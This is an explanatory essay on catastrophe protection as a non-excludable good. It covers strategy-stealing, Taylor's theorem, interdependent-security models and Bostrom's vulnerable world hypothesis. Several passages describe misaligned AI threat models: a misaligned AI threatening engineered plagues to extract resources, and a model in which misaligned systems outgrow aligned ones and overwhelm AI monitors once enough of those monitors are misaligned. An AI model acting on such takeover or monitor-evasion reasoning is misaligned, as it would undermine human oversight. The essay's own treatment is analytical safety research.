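# Protection from catastrophes caused by others as a non-excludable good

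## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Economists call a good non-excludable when its supplier cannot keep people who have not paid from benefiting. Street lighting and national defence are the usual examples. Protection from catastrophes caused by others, whether with a pathogen, a weapon or an AI system, also looks non-excludable, because whoever stops such a catastrophe stops it for everyone. A more contested extension of this idea is that a group, however rich and careful, may be unable to buy this protection in proportion to its wealth, the way it can buy land or food.

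A group that owns a tenth of the world's resources could be a country, an alliance or a scattered minority with a common outlook. It can keep its farmland and preserve a tenth of the world's forest whatever the owners of the rest decide, but it is hard to say what a tenth of the world's safety would be. Even if the group runs its own laboratories well and has never had a leak, its members could still be harmed if a stranger on another continent releases a dangerous pathogen.

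A tenth of the protection might mean a tenth of the world's prevention effort. It can hardly mean a one-in-ten chance of survival, which no rich group would settle for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a release that kills everyone is 20%, and that each tenth of an all-out world effort lowers it by two percentage points. If the group pays for one tenth, the chance falls to 18% for everybody, including people who paid nothing, and the group still faces the danger that the other nine-tenths would have removed. The group could instead spend the money on its own filters, vaccines and shelters, hoping to end up much safer than its neighbours. The dispute is mostly about whether that spending would buy much protection.

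Influence may be divisible in proportion to resources, but safety is not. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher paulfchristiano (2019) examined the idea that any way of gaining long-run influence open to one group is open to any other group of similar size. If that holds, a group with a tenth of the resources should keep roughly a tenth of the influence.

### Excludability and rivalry

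A good is excludable when its supplier can keep non-payers from benefiting, and rival when one person's use leaves less of it for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives an example of each of the four combinations. Rice is excludable and rival, because the seller can withhold it and Sally cannot eat a grain that Bob has eaten. A film in a cinema is excludable but not rival, because the cinema can turn away people without tickets but one viewer does not use up the film. Fish stocks are rival but non-excludable. A street light is neither excludable nor rival, because Bob cannot stop his neighbour from walking home by it and her doing so leaves him no less light.

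Economists now use the term "public good" only for things, such as street lights, that are both non-excludable and non-rival. Paul Samuelson's 1954 paper, which textbooks usually credit with the idea, defined a collective consumption good by non-rivalry alone, meaning that each person's consumption of it "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption of that good". Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, traces the non-excludability criterion to the economist Richard Musgrave. In 1941 Musgrave argued that people will hold back their contributions if they know that nobody can exclude them from the benefits, and in 1969 he became the first to use both criteria in one definition.

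Non-rivalry and non-excludability affect the careful group differently. Non-rivalry benefits the group, because if it stops a pathogen, the billions of outsiders who also survive take nothing away from its own survival. Non-excludability is a problem, because outsiders who will survive anyway have little reason to help pay. It also means that nobody can opt out of a public good or buy more of it for themselves. Citizens all get the same amount of national defence, whether they want more or less. Similarly, a group that would gladly pay for near-certain protection against pandemics gets whatever level of prevention the world as a whole produces.

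A good can also change category. Radio broadcasts were non-excludable until digital technology let broadcasters shut out non-payers. British lighthouse keepers could not charge passing ships for the light, but ports could charge ships that docked, and these dues often paid for the lighthouses. A public good is also public only to a particular population. Fire protection in Lower Manhattan, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, does nothing for the Bronx. How far a protection extends therefore matters a great deal to the careful group. A quarantine around an island, for example, is a public good for the islanders but protects no one else.

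*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) classes pandemic prevention as a global public good because contagions cross borders regardless of national measures. This is fair as a generalisation, though it leaves open how much harm a contagion does after it crosses. The paper also distinguishes AI safety from the inputs to it, and the same distinction applies to laboratories. Specialists, funding and computing power are rival and excludable, but the protection they produce largely is not, so a group can own every input and still be unable to keep the protection to itself.

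### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument goes as follows.

1. Some actors can cause harm that reaches everyone, including groups that had no part in it.
2. The main remedy is prevention at source, meaning action that stops a catastrophe from starting, and this benefits everyone whether or not they paid.
3. Private shielding, meaning action that lowers the harm to one group once a catastrophe has started, is weak or costly against harm of this kind.
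4. So a group's safety does not follow its share of resources.

Premise 1 can be quite modest, since a single actor with the means to cause a catastrophe and a small chance of using them would be enough. Anyone who accepts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis will also accept the premise. That hypothesis holds that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

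Premise 2 covers some very different tasks. The economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods by whose effort determines the supply, and AI Impacts (2016) reprinted his table. He classed suppressing an outbreak at its source as depending on the single best effort, because one capable actor can do it for everyone. Securing nuclear materials depends on the weakest effort, because the least careful holder determines how safe everyone is. Both kinds of prevention benefit people who did not pay, but they differ a good deal in what a tenth of the world's money could achieve. A rich group can send a team to an outbreak more easily than it can make every government secure its nuclear materials.

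The argument depends mostly on premise 3, that shielding is "weak or costly", and the history of smallpox suggests some care in stating it. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* recounts that smallpox was killing over a million people a year when the eradication campaign began, almost all of them in poor countries. Vaccination protected the rich countries, but they still gained from eradication because the vaccine was expensive and had dangers of its own, and they could then stop using it. Shielding in this case was costly but not weak. It could be much weaker against a new pathogen with no vaccine, but the premise treats two problems alike when one is less serious, since a rich group can bear the cost of a shield that works.

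If safety does not depend on a group's share of resources, a group with no money may be as safe as the richest, provided somebody else prevents the catastrophe. Concluding that the careful tenth stays in danger therefore requires two more assumptions, that it cannot secure prevention with its own resources and that nobody else will do so.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Calling protection "non-excludable" can confuse two claims. One is that a group cannot keep others from benefiting from the prevention it pays for. The other is that a group cannot buy enough safety for itself alone. Economists use the term only for the first, but the second describes the danger to a careful group.

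The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he ends up 50 behind, while Sally listens for free and is 100 ahead. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so the station never opens. If the station cost 80 instead, Bob would come out 20 ahead by buying it himself even if Sally refused to pay, though he might delay in the hope that she would pay first. The broadcast would be just as non-excludable as before, but the station would now cost less than it is worth to Bob alone.

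Asteroid defence is the same case on the largest scale. The commentary in Resources describes a hypothetical massive asteroid that would hit the Earth in 25 years and almost certainly cause human extinction unless someone deflected it. No country could deflect it for its own citizens only, so the spillover is complete. Yet a single country would gain even by paying for the whole project, and the commentary concludes that the project would certainly get funded if the engineering were feasible. That may be too confident about governments, but complete spillover still need not cause any shortfall in funding.

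A group can also escape a shortfall by protecting itself rather than preventing the harm at its source. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) compares two defences against theft. A burglar alarm with a sign on the lawn protects the house that has it, whatever the neighbours do, and diverts burglars to other houses. A tracking device hidden in a car gives some protection to every car owner in the area, because thieves cannot tell which cars carry one. By the estimates the paper cites, the people who install the device receive less than a tenth of its total benefit. Even when the threat is much the same, whether protection spills over depends on the technique, and a buyer who dislikes spillover can sometimes choose a technique without it.

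A group may be unable to provide a good alone even if the good is excludable. A self-sufficient settlement off the Earth would be about as excludable as a good can be, but a group with a tenth of the world's wealth might still be unable to build one. So the plentiful evidence that prevention benefits everyone does not by itself show that a careful group cannot protect itself. That conclusion also requires evidence that the group can neither secure the prevention alone nor shield itself well enough to do without it.

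### Sharing a risk and sharing a fate

"Harm that reaches everyone" can refer to a shared risk or a shared fate. Groups share a risk when the same kind of event threatens all of them but may hit each one separately. They share a fate when either all survive or all die. Imagine a hundred groups, each with a 10% chance of destruction in both cases. If they share only a risk, and the events are independent, about ten groups will be destroyed and the rest can rebuild. If they share a fate, there is a 90% chance that all of them survive and a 10% chance that none do.

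In Kunreuther and Heal's main model, a careless neighbour reduces the value of an agent's own precautions. Each agent, such as an airline, can pay a cost c for precautions that remove all danger from its own side. Without them, it faces a probability p of causing itself a loss L. A careless neighbour can also damage it with probability q, whether or not it takes precautions. An agent with no neighbours should pay whenever c is less than pL. An agent with one careless neighbour should pay only if c is less than pL(1 − q), because the neighbour may cause the loss that the precautions were meant to prevent.

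In the paper's numerical example, p is 0.1, q is 0.2, L is 1,000 and c is 95. If the neighbour is careful, precautions cost 95 and save 100, so they are worthwhile. If the neighbour is careless, precautions save only 80. The careful agent's expected cost is then 295, compared with 280 if it were careless too. The paper's real-world example is Pan Am flight 103, which was destroyed in 1988 by a bomb in a bag that had been checked in on another airline and then transferred. The loss contributed to Pan Am's collapse.

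The airlines share a risk rather than a fate, because one bag destroys only one plane. Kunreuther and Heal contrast them with a computer network, which is much closer to a shared fate because an intruder who gets into one machine can compromise all the others. With ten agents, nine of them careless, and the same values of p, q and L, the careful agent's expected loss from the others is about 183 in the airline case and 866 in the network. Its precautions are worth about 82 and 13 respectively. As the number of careless agents grows without limit, the airline's expected loss from others settles near 181, because the dangerous bags are spread over more planes. In the network, that loss approaches the full 1,000 and the value of precautions approaches zero.

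In a later newspaper article, *In a networked world, no longer controlling our own destinies*, Heal and Kunreuther (2010) drew the conclusion stated in the title. That is about right for the network, but it overstates their own result for the airlines, since a careful airline among careless ones keeps most of the benefit of its care. The model also leaves out any way for the careful group to shield itself, because an airline can screen the bags it checks in but not the bags that others hand over. It therefore shows what follows if premise 3 is true, but cannot show that premise 3 is true.

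A strict shared fate has the same limitation in a more extreme form. If everyone lives or everyone dies, private shielding is useless by definition, because a group whose shield worked would have survived the others. Anyone who describes a catastrophe that way has already accepted premise 3. Most of the dangers in question need a looser description. A pathogen might reach every country and kill half the people in most of them, but only one in twenty where people had good filters and a few weeks' warning. Every country would have been exposed, but a group's spending on protection would still have greatly affected how many of its members survived.

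## Why a share of influence can be kept and a share of safety may not be

There is a fairly careful argument that a group can keep its share of influence over the long-run future, at least on average. But the argument depends on specific conditions, and a catastrophe breaks at least one of them, so a group could accept the whole argument and still be in danger.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

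In the example paulfchristiano uses to introduce the strategy-stealing assumption, a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend) controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, each ends up with as much influence as the AI, and humans together end up with 99%.

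The assumption is meant to justify that "if", since it gives each human group a strategy as good as the AI's. The influence that the strategy captures has to be flexible, so that the humans can decide later how to use it, because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. Despite its name, the assumption only requires that an equally good strategy exist, not that anyone watch a rival and imitate it. Imitation would often come too late, as it would for a gunfighter who waited to copy his opponent's draw.

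Copying a rival's strategy is quite plausible when the strategy is for making money. An AI that works faithfully for its owners can make the same investments as a misaligned one, and its owners get the profits. Copying is less plausible when a strategy depends on the size of the group using it. People with a common outlook can favour each other in business, but a small group gains little by doing so. As paulfchristiano notes, a majority can therefore steal strategies from a minority, but not the other way around.

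paulfchristiano calls the assumption not really true, but a good enough approximation to act on. Wei Dai, whom he credits with pressing two of the objections to it, questioned in the comments whether "assumption" was the right word, since the real proposal seemed to be that people should work to make it true. paulfchristiano replied that he had meant something to grant for the sake of argument, for example when arguing that a particular way of building AI would turn out acceptably, though he agreed that the research goal needed a better name. The difference matters in practice to a careful group, because it cannot rely on the assumption until somebody has made it true.

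### Taylor's theorem

The argument from symmetry goes back to a theorem by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor about unit-sum games. In these games, the players' shares are never negative and always add up to one, so no action can reduce the total. The shares depend on every player's action and on some unknown fact about the world. The game is symmetric if it matters only which actions the players take and not who takes them, so two players who swap actions also swap shares.

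Taylor's Theorem 2 applies to any whole number k greater than 1. If a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players and knows everyone else's strategies, it has a strategy that gives it an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

The proof treats everyone outside the coalition as one opposing group, with m members. Since that group is at most 1/k of the players, the coalition has enough members to form k − 1 teams of m, perhaps with some left over. Each team chooses its actions with the same probabilities as the opposing group, independently of the other teams. By symmetry, the k − 1 teams and the opposing group all have the same expected share. These k equal shares add up to at most one, so the opposing group can expect at most 1/k, and the coalition gets the rest.

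Suppose seven of ten players form a coalition against the other three. Seven tenths is more than two thirds but less than three quarters, so k is 3. The coalition forms two teams of three, with one player left over, and both teams copy the opposing trio. None of the three trios can expect more than a third of the total, so the coalition can expect at least two thirds. In the example with the AI, k is 100, the humans form 99 teams, and the guarantee is the full 99%. The teams act independently, so the majority needs no better coordination than the minority has.

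The coalition of seven holds 70% of the places but is guaranteed only 67%, and a coalition can actually end up with less than its share in this way. In one example, five players each stake a fifth of the total and choose red or blue. Those who choose the more popular colour forfeit their stakes to those who choose the less popular one. Two of the players agree that one will always pick red and the other blue. If the remaining three all pick blue, the pair's red player wins everything. If two of them pick blue and one picks red, the two red players get half each, and one of them belongs to the pair. Three fifths of the players can therefore get no more than half the total, which is the share the theorem guarantees them when k is 2.

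The theorem guarantees nothing to a group with a tenth of the world's resources. Taylor's Theorem 1 describes symmetric unit-sum games in which a majority can take nearly everything. Suppose ten players each choose a number from 1 to 100, and those who choose the most popular number split the total. Nine of them secretly agree on a number picked at random. The tenth player has a 1% chance of guessing it and would then get a tenth of the total, so its expected share is 0.1%. A careful group with a tenth of the resources can hope to keep its share if the other nine tenths are also divided into competing groups, but Taylor's results don't help it if the others unite against it.

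### What a catastrophe breaks

The theorem applies only if the game is both unit-sum and symmetric. If a catastrophe destroys everything, every share is zero, so the shares no longer add up to one. If a hostile AI takes everything, the shares still add up to one, but the game is not symmetric, because the AI must have had options that human groups of the same size lacked. Perhaps it could make better plans than any of them, or release a plague that could not hurt it.

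A game can also meet both conditions and be deadly. Suppose ten groups of equal size fight until one has everything, and each is equally likely to win. No resources are wasted and no group has a special advantage, so each group's expected share is 10%, the same as it started with, but each has a 90% chance of ending with nothing. The theorem is only about the average outcome, and people who want to be safe also care about the chance of losing everything.

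When everything might be destroyed, a simple formula gives a group's expected influence, provided that the catastrophe spares everyone or no one:

expected influence = share if the world survives × chance that the world survives

If humans would keep 99% of the influence in a surviving world, but the world has only a 60% chance of surviving, their expected share of influence is 99% × 0.6 = 59.4%. For a group that would keep 10%, the expected share is 6%. Strategy-stealing helps a group keep its share but doesn't improve its chance of survival. That chance is the same for every group because the formula assumes that all groups survive or die together, so none can shield itself from a catastrophe.

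The formula also suggests how careful groups could lose influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prevention programme would use up 1% of the world's resources and raise the chance of survival from 80% to 82%. If a group with a tenth of those resources pays for it, its expected influence falls from 8% to 9% × 0.82, or about 7.4%. If a group with the other nine tenths pays, its expected influence rises from 72% to about 73%. The small group gains from the programme only if somebody else pays. A small group that cares only about influence would leave prevention to others, while one that cares about survival for its own sake might pay and see its share shrink.

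### Fragility, threats and recklessness

paulfchristiano lists eleven ways in which strategy-stealing could fail. He thinks the most important is that people might learn to build smart AIs without learning to align them, in which case only those who happened to want what the AIs want could use the strategy of building one. Three of his other cases are about one group's power to harm another.

Human fragility could give an AI that only wants paperclips an advantage over one that serves humans. It could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people live on. The AI that serves humans has to keep them alive, partly because they want to live and partly because it needs them to work out what they want and tell it. The advantage could also go to the human side, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure. As a last resort, he suggests putting people into storage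 and reviving them later. He thinks this would work and will almost certainly not be necessary, but that most people would be very unhappy in a world where it was. His argument is more reassuring about the survival of human influence than about safety in the ordinary sense.

If 99% of agents have one set of values and 1% have another, the minority could also threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority cannot copy this, because it would lose 99% of the world by carrying out the threat, while the minority would lose only 1%. If the majority refuses, it keeps its 99% unless the minority carries out the threat, so it does better to concede if it thinks the chance of that is above about 49.5%. If the minority demands only a tenth of the world, that threshold falls to about 9%.

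These sums leave out other minorities who might make the same demand after seeing it work. A majority that expected this might do better to refuse everyone, accepting some risk that one of the minorities was serious. paulfchristiano has no strong view about how severe this problem is but says it could be a big deal.

He is less worried about recklessness. People who do not care whether the world is destroyed can use productive but risky strategies that cautious people cannot copy. He does not think this is a big problem overall, because it seems much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident. Fewer people are trying to kill everyone, but he thinks the difference in numbers is too small to make recklessness the greater danger. He adds that this depends on the technology of the day and that he could easily be wrong. Even if he is right, his argument should not reassure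 a careful group much, because it rests on murderous people being more dangerous than reckless ones, and the group needs protection from both.

Agents with ordinary values can also be reckless. In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggested that less reflective or cautious agents might have a competitive advantage even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. A laboratory that skips its safety checks because nobody there has thought hard about them can move as fast as one that skips them out of indifference.

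### A game in which the cautious player gives up

Wei Dai devised a game to show how the mere possibility of destruction can move influence from one player to another. A and B are competing, and at most one can win. A wants to win but would be fairly content if B won. B cares only about winning.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

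A moves first and can press a button, surrender or pass. If A presses the button, there is a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A surrenders, B wins. If A passes, B gets the same three options with the roles reversed. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

We can solve the game by working backward. When B has the button, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B will press. A can predict this. If A passes, B presses and wins with 60% probability, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. If A presses, A gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If A surrenders, B wins for certain and A gets 2. So A surrenders, even though A has the same button as B and the first chance to use it.

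Nobody presses the button, but A has lost the whole contest because B was willing to run a risk that A wanted to avoid. Easier negotiation would not help A, because B already has the best result B can get, so no available agreement would be better for both players. A gave up influence for safety, and this worked because B was the only rival. If a second rival also had a button, surrendering to B would not stop that rival from pressing it.

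If the values of winning and losing stay the same, A surrenders only when the chance that the button ruins both players is between a third and a half. If the chance is 20%, pressing is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to A, which is more than surrendering, so A presses and both players face the danger. If it is 60%, pressing is no longer worthwhile for B, so both pass and A gets an average of 2.5. The game proves that a player can lose everything through caution even when its options are as good as its rival's. It doesn't show how often real contests fall within that range of risk.

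### How far the contest is unit-sum

Wei Dai offered the game as evidence that people in AI safety rely too much on strategy-stealing, given that the world in general and technological races in particular are obviously not zero-sum. A zero-sum game is equivalent to a unit-sum game, except that the players' payoffs add up to zero instead of one. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Dai had named in the criticism, replied that the situation is mostly unit-sum once alignment is almost completely solved, at least for people who care mainly about the very long run. They want long-lasting resources, most of which are in space, and little that happens on Earth changes how much there is to divide.

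He allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything it reached. According to a comment on Carlsmith's talk, if vacuum decay is possible, agents with very few resources might be able to destroy everything unless somebody policed them everywhere. A careful group has to worry about this kind of danger, and a few such exceptions would be enough to make the chance of survival more important than the division of shares.

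Wei Dai answered that the race to settle space might itself be wasteful, and illustrated this with a small model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by using up part of what they have. If A uses up a and B uses up b, A ends up with (0.5 − a) + a/(a + b). Each player's best choice, given that the other is doing the same, is to use up 0.25. They split the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 each. If both had used up almost nothing, each would have finished with almost 1. Greenblatt doubted that the real race would be like this. He thought, though not very confidently, that a very small fraction of resources would be enough to send probes at nearly the highest possible speed, so using more would not help.

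The model is not unit-sum, since a quarter of the possible total disappears, but both players still end up with half of what is left, so neither loses relative influence. Carlsmith argues that people too often confuse this kind of waste with a failure of strategy-stealing. In a wasteful race, all the competitors would prefer to slow down and would benefit from a credible agreement to do so. Strategy-stealing fails when one side has an advantage that the other cannot copy, and an agreement may then be impossible because the advantaged side has no reason to want one. His main example is agents with a "locust-like" value system, who want only to consume resources as fast as possible and so have no objection to the waste. B in the button game is similar, since B has nothing to gain from a truce.

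Greenblatt also conceded that a group might have to take aggressive and undesirable measures to defend its share, such as staying in a "biobunker", a sealed shelter against pathogens, and limiting its exposure to outside ideas. Even if these measures worked, the group could keep all of its influence while losing much of what people normally want from safety. Another defence of share-keeping in the same debate expects humans with faithful, extremely capable AI representatives to do well, provided that people are already physically robust to weapons such as engineered pathogens. That condition assumes an answer to the question of whether a careful group can protect itself. The writer was optimistic that making people this robust would take only a year or two once such AIs existed.

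Another reply was that only two of the eleven failure cases depend on whether the contest is unit-sum. That count seems about right, and the two are probably threats and recklessness. Wei Dai's game therefore leaves most of the original list standing, which makes it a narrower criticism than it first appears. But proving that the contest is unit-sum would not show that strategy-stealing works either, because most of the remaining cases concern advantages that only some groups have. In one of these, paulfchristiano supposes that an AI with 1% of resources spends all of them on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs. The AI then ends up with roughly 10% of the influence without destroying anything. A group that spends heavily on its own protection is in the same position as those humans, because when it spends resources on filters and guards, its rivals can invest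 the same amount instead.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes a more recent version of the same difficulty. In its model, AI systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned systems leave part of their resources to humans, while misaligned ones keep everything. If any AI with resources is insufficiently aligned, the human share eventually falls to a low baseline or below. Even a small handicap for aligned systems is enough to cause this if it lasts. If they start with 99 times the resources of misaligned systems and give humans a tenth of what they have in each round of growth, the misaligned systems catch up after about 44 rounds.

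### Stopping a minority without copying it

Strategy-stealing may be the wrong thing for a majority to attempt. paulfchristiano notes that a large coalition of humans does not have to copy a minority that is doing something bad, because the coalition can stop them. It could tax people who save everything for the future, or agree to crush unscrupulous competitors. This answers several of the failure cases he raises. For example, a majority cannot copy a threat to destroy the world, but it may be able to disarm the people making it.

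To stop a minority planning a surprise attack, the majority has to find it, and the minority has every reason to hide. The majority also has to act while it is still strong enough. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, monitors can keep misaligned systems from spreading if the expected penalty, the share of resources they can expect to take from a misaligned system, is at least the share that an aligned system leaves to humans. Suppose an aligned system leaves 10%, and monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take 40% of the resources of each. The expected penalty is then 20%, which is more than enough. But if the monitors are themselves AIs drawn from the same population, fewer of them are reliable as misalignment spreads. Once half the population is misaligned, the expected penalty falls to 10%, and beyond that point the misaligned systems take over.

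Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition of this kind, but the prospect frightens him because the same powers could produce tyranny or stagnation. A careful group that owns a tenth of the world's resources would also have to win over the owners of more than another four tenths to form a majority. If that majority then stopped an attack on the whole world, the people who had refused to join would be just as safe as its members.

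## How danger grows with the number of actors able to cause it

Where no majority forms to stop attacks, each group controls only its own conduct, so its safety depends on how many other groups could cause a catastrophe and how likely each is to do so. A simple model shows how these risks add up when no group has private shielding.

### A hundred holders

Imagine 100 groups of equal size, each holding a technology that could kill everyone. Every year each group has a 0.1% chance of setting off the catastrophe, whether through malice or by accident, and no group's behaviour affects another's. With n holders, a yearly chance p for each of them and a period of t years,

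chance that everyone survives = (1 − p)^(n × t)

If 100 actors each have an independent 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through one year without one is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%. Over ten years it falls to 0.999^1000, or about 36.8%. None of the actors looks especially dangerous, since each has only about a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the decade.

| Holders that make themselves perfectly safe | Everyone's chance of surviving ten years |
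|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% |
| 1 | 37.1% |
| 10 | 40.6% |
| 50 | 60.6% |
| 90 | 90.5% |
| 99 | 99.0% |

If one of the 100 holders removes all the danger it controls, its own chance of avoiding catastrophe rises by less than half a percentage point. If ten holders do so, the chance rises by about four points. If ninety do so, everyone's chance rises to 90.5%, and the ten careless holders benefit as much as the rest.

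A holder's care is worth more when other holders are careful too, as in Kunreuther and Heal's computer network. The first holder to become safe adds about 0.4 points, and the ninetieth adds about 0.9. Holders therefore have the least reason to become careful when most others are careless, which is when the danger is greatest.

The physician John Sotos (2017) used the same formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* to estimate how long a civilization might last. If E people or groups are able to end it, and each has a yearly chance P of doing so, there is a 50% chance that it will have ended after about 0.7/(E × P) years. For the hundred holders, this is about seven years.

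To gauge E, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. He found about 1.56 million author names on papers about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015, nearly 180,000 of them on five or more papers. He accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms, but thinks a few innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000. If each person had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of ending civilization, the total risk would reach 1% in about ten years. If E rose to a million, each person's chance would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk that low. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the author count only measures how many people have relevant skills and the values of P are guesses.

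### Danger without resources

In the model so far, each holder has 1% of the world's resources and 1% of the danger. Perfectly safe groups could instead own 99% of the resources, with 100 small groups sharing the last 1%. If each small group still had a 0.1% yearly chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving ten years would again be 36.8%, because the formula does not include resources. The safe owners would keep 99% of the influence in any world that survived, but would have a 63% chance of dying within the decade.

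How closely this resembles the real world depends on what share of the world's resources it takes to cause a catastrophe. If it takes 1%, at most 100 groups can have enough at once, and if safe owners hold 99%, at most one other group can. If it takes 0.01%, the 1% that safe owners don't hold is enough for 100 groups.

Nuclear weapons have been expensive enough to keep the number of actors able to end civilization small. Sotos puts this number, E, at about 2 for the present, meaning the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though bomb designs are comparatively well known. To be counted, an actor must be able to obtain the weapon and deliver it on a scale that ends civilization. A contagious pathogen would be much easier to deliver because it spreads by itself.

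In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) describes a trend toward more actors being able to cause catastrophe. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, though maintaining the threat took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He argues that in 2026 bioengineering plausibly allows smaller actors to cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost.

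### What the model assumes

The formula treats the holders as independent, but real holders are not. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses nearly the same calculation for secret weapons programmes. If an average of 0.4 programmes go undetected per decade, the chance of at least one in a decade is 33%. The paper acknowledges that real decisions to build nuclear weapons are not independent.

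Dependence between holders' risks can make the world safer or more dangerous. Suppose each holder keeps its 0.1% yearly risk, but the only danger is a flaw in software they all use, so either all of them fail together or none does. The yearly chance of catastrophe is then only 0.1%, and the chance of surviving ten years is 99%. If instead no two holders would ever fail in the same year, the yearly chance is 10% and ten-year survival is 34.9%. Independence is therefore close to the worst case when the individual risks are fixed. But an arms race could raise those risks by making every holder more reckless. If each yearly risk rose to 0.2% and failures were independent, ten-year survival would fall to 13.5%.

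Uncertainty about the risk also affects the chance of survival. If the yearly risk seems equally likely to be 0.2% for every holder or zero for every holder, the average is still 0.1%, but the chance of surviving ten years is now halfway between 13.5% and 100%, or about 57%. Sotos writes that letting P vary around its average lowers survival, which would make his own estimates the best case. He is right if some holders are known to be more dangerous than others, but wrong if the uncertainty is about how dangerous holders are in general.

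A constant yearly risk, however small, makes catastrophe almost certain eventually. The hundred holders have less than a 1% chance of going fifty years without one. In Sotos's calculations, a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190 if the number of actors grows by 1% a year. But if the risk halved every year, perhaps because near misses frightened people into being careful, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 82%.

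The assumption that matters most to a careful group is that any catastrophe kills everyone. If each catastrophe instead killed a random half of the population, each person's chance of surviving the decade would be about 61%, and somebody would almost certainly survive. Sotos applies the model to each planet separately, because one attack is unlikely to destroy civilizations on several planets.

He also describes an earlier model, published by Cooper in 2013, in which attacks do not kill everyone. The population starts at ten billion and grows by 2% a year. Each person has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population, so there are roughly a thousand attacks in the first year. Yet the population takes 8,000 years on average to fall below 4,000, which Cooper counts as extinction. This is probably because the attacks also kill future attackers.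 Once more than 99.99% of people have died and 300,000 are left, an attack would come only every 33 years or so and the population could nearly double in between, so humanity would last for millennia after the collapse.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

With 1,000 holders instead of 100, the chance of surviving ten years falls to about one in 22,000. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers whether some technology could make catastrophe almost that certain in the real world. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that can't be put back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn might contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

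Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but Bostrom imagines a world in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough. In that world, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but students shut out of their subject would have wondered what the danger was, and some would have worked it out. Even if governments had banned glass, pieces of it would have remained everywhere.

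If nuclear bombs had been easy to make, as in Bostrom's thought experiment, nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. In his optimistic version, governments keep order through constant surveillance and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic one, order collapses until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns whenever a recovering society relearns how to make glass and electricity.

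In this scenario, hundreds of people each destroy a city without coordinating, and none of them destroys civilization alone. Bostrom contrasts this with a case in which five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device. That might not be enough to devastate civilization, because most cities would probably escape. Fewer incidents are needed when each one does more harm. If the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

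The hypothesis applies only while the world remains in what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

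Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would cause a catastrophe if they could, even if they were certain to be caught and punished. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

Shrinking the apocalyptic residual might help less than expected. In the model, halving the number of holders cuts the ten-year chance of catastrophe from 63% to 39%, but Bostrom suggests that halving the residual would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%. His figure is lower because he does not know how many destroyers it would take. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people, a billion, or everyone, and he treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. Halving the residual is only about 0.3 of a step on that scale, so if the possibilities span four steps,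 it changes the outcome in about 7.5% of cases.

Having few actors able to cause a catastrophe does not guarantee safety. Easy mass destruction is only one of four types of vulnerability in Bostrom's paper. In another, "safe first strike", only a few powerful states can cause the devastation, but they have strong incentives to do it. This might have happened in the Cold War if missile submarines had been easy to track, since the side that attacked first could have escaped retaliation. If two states each have a 5% chance per year of causing the devastation, the chance of avoiding it for ten years is about 36%, almost the same as with 100 actors at 0.1% each.

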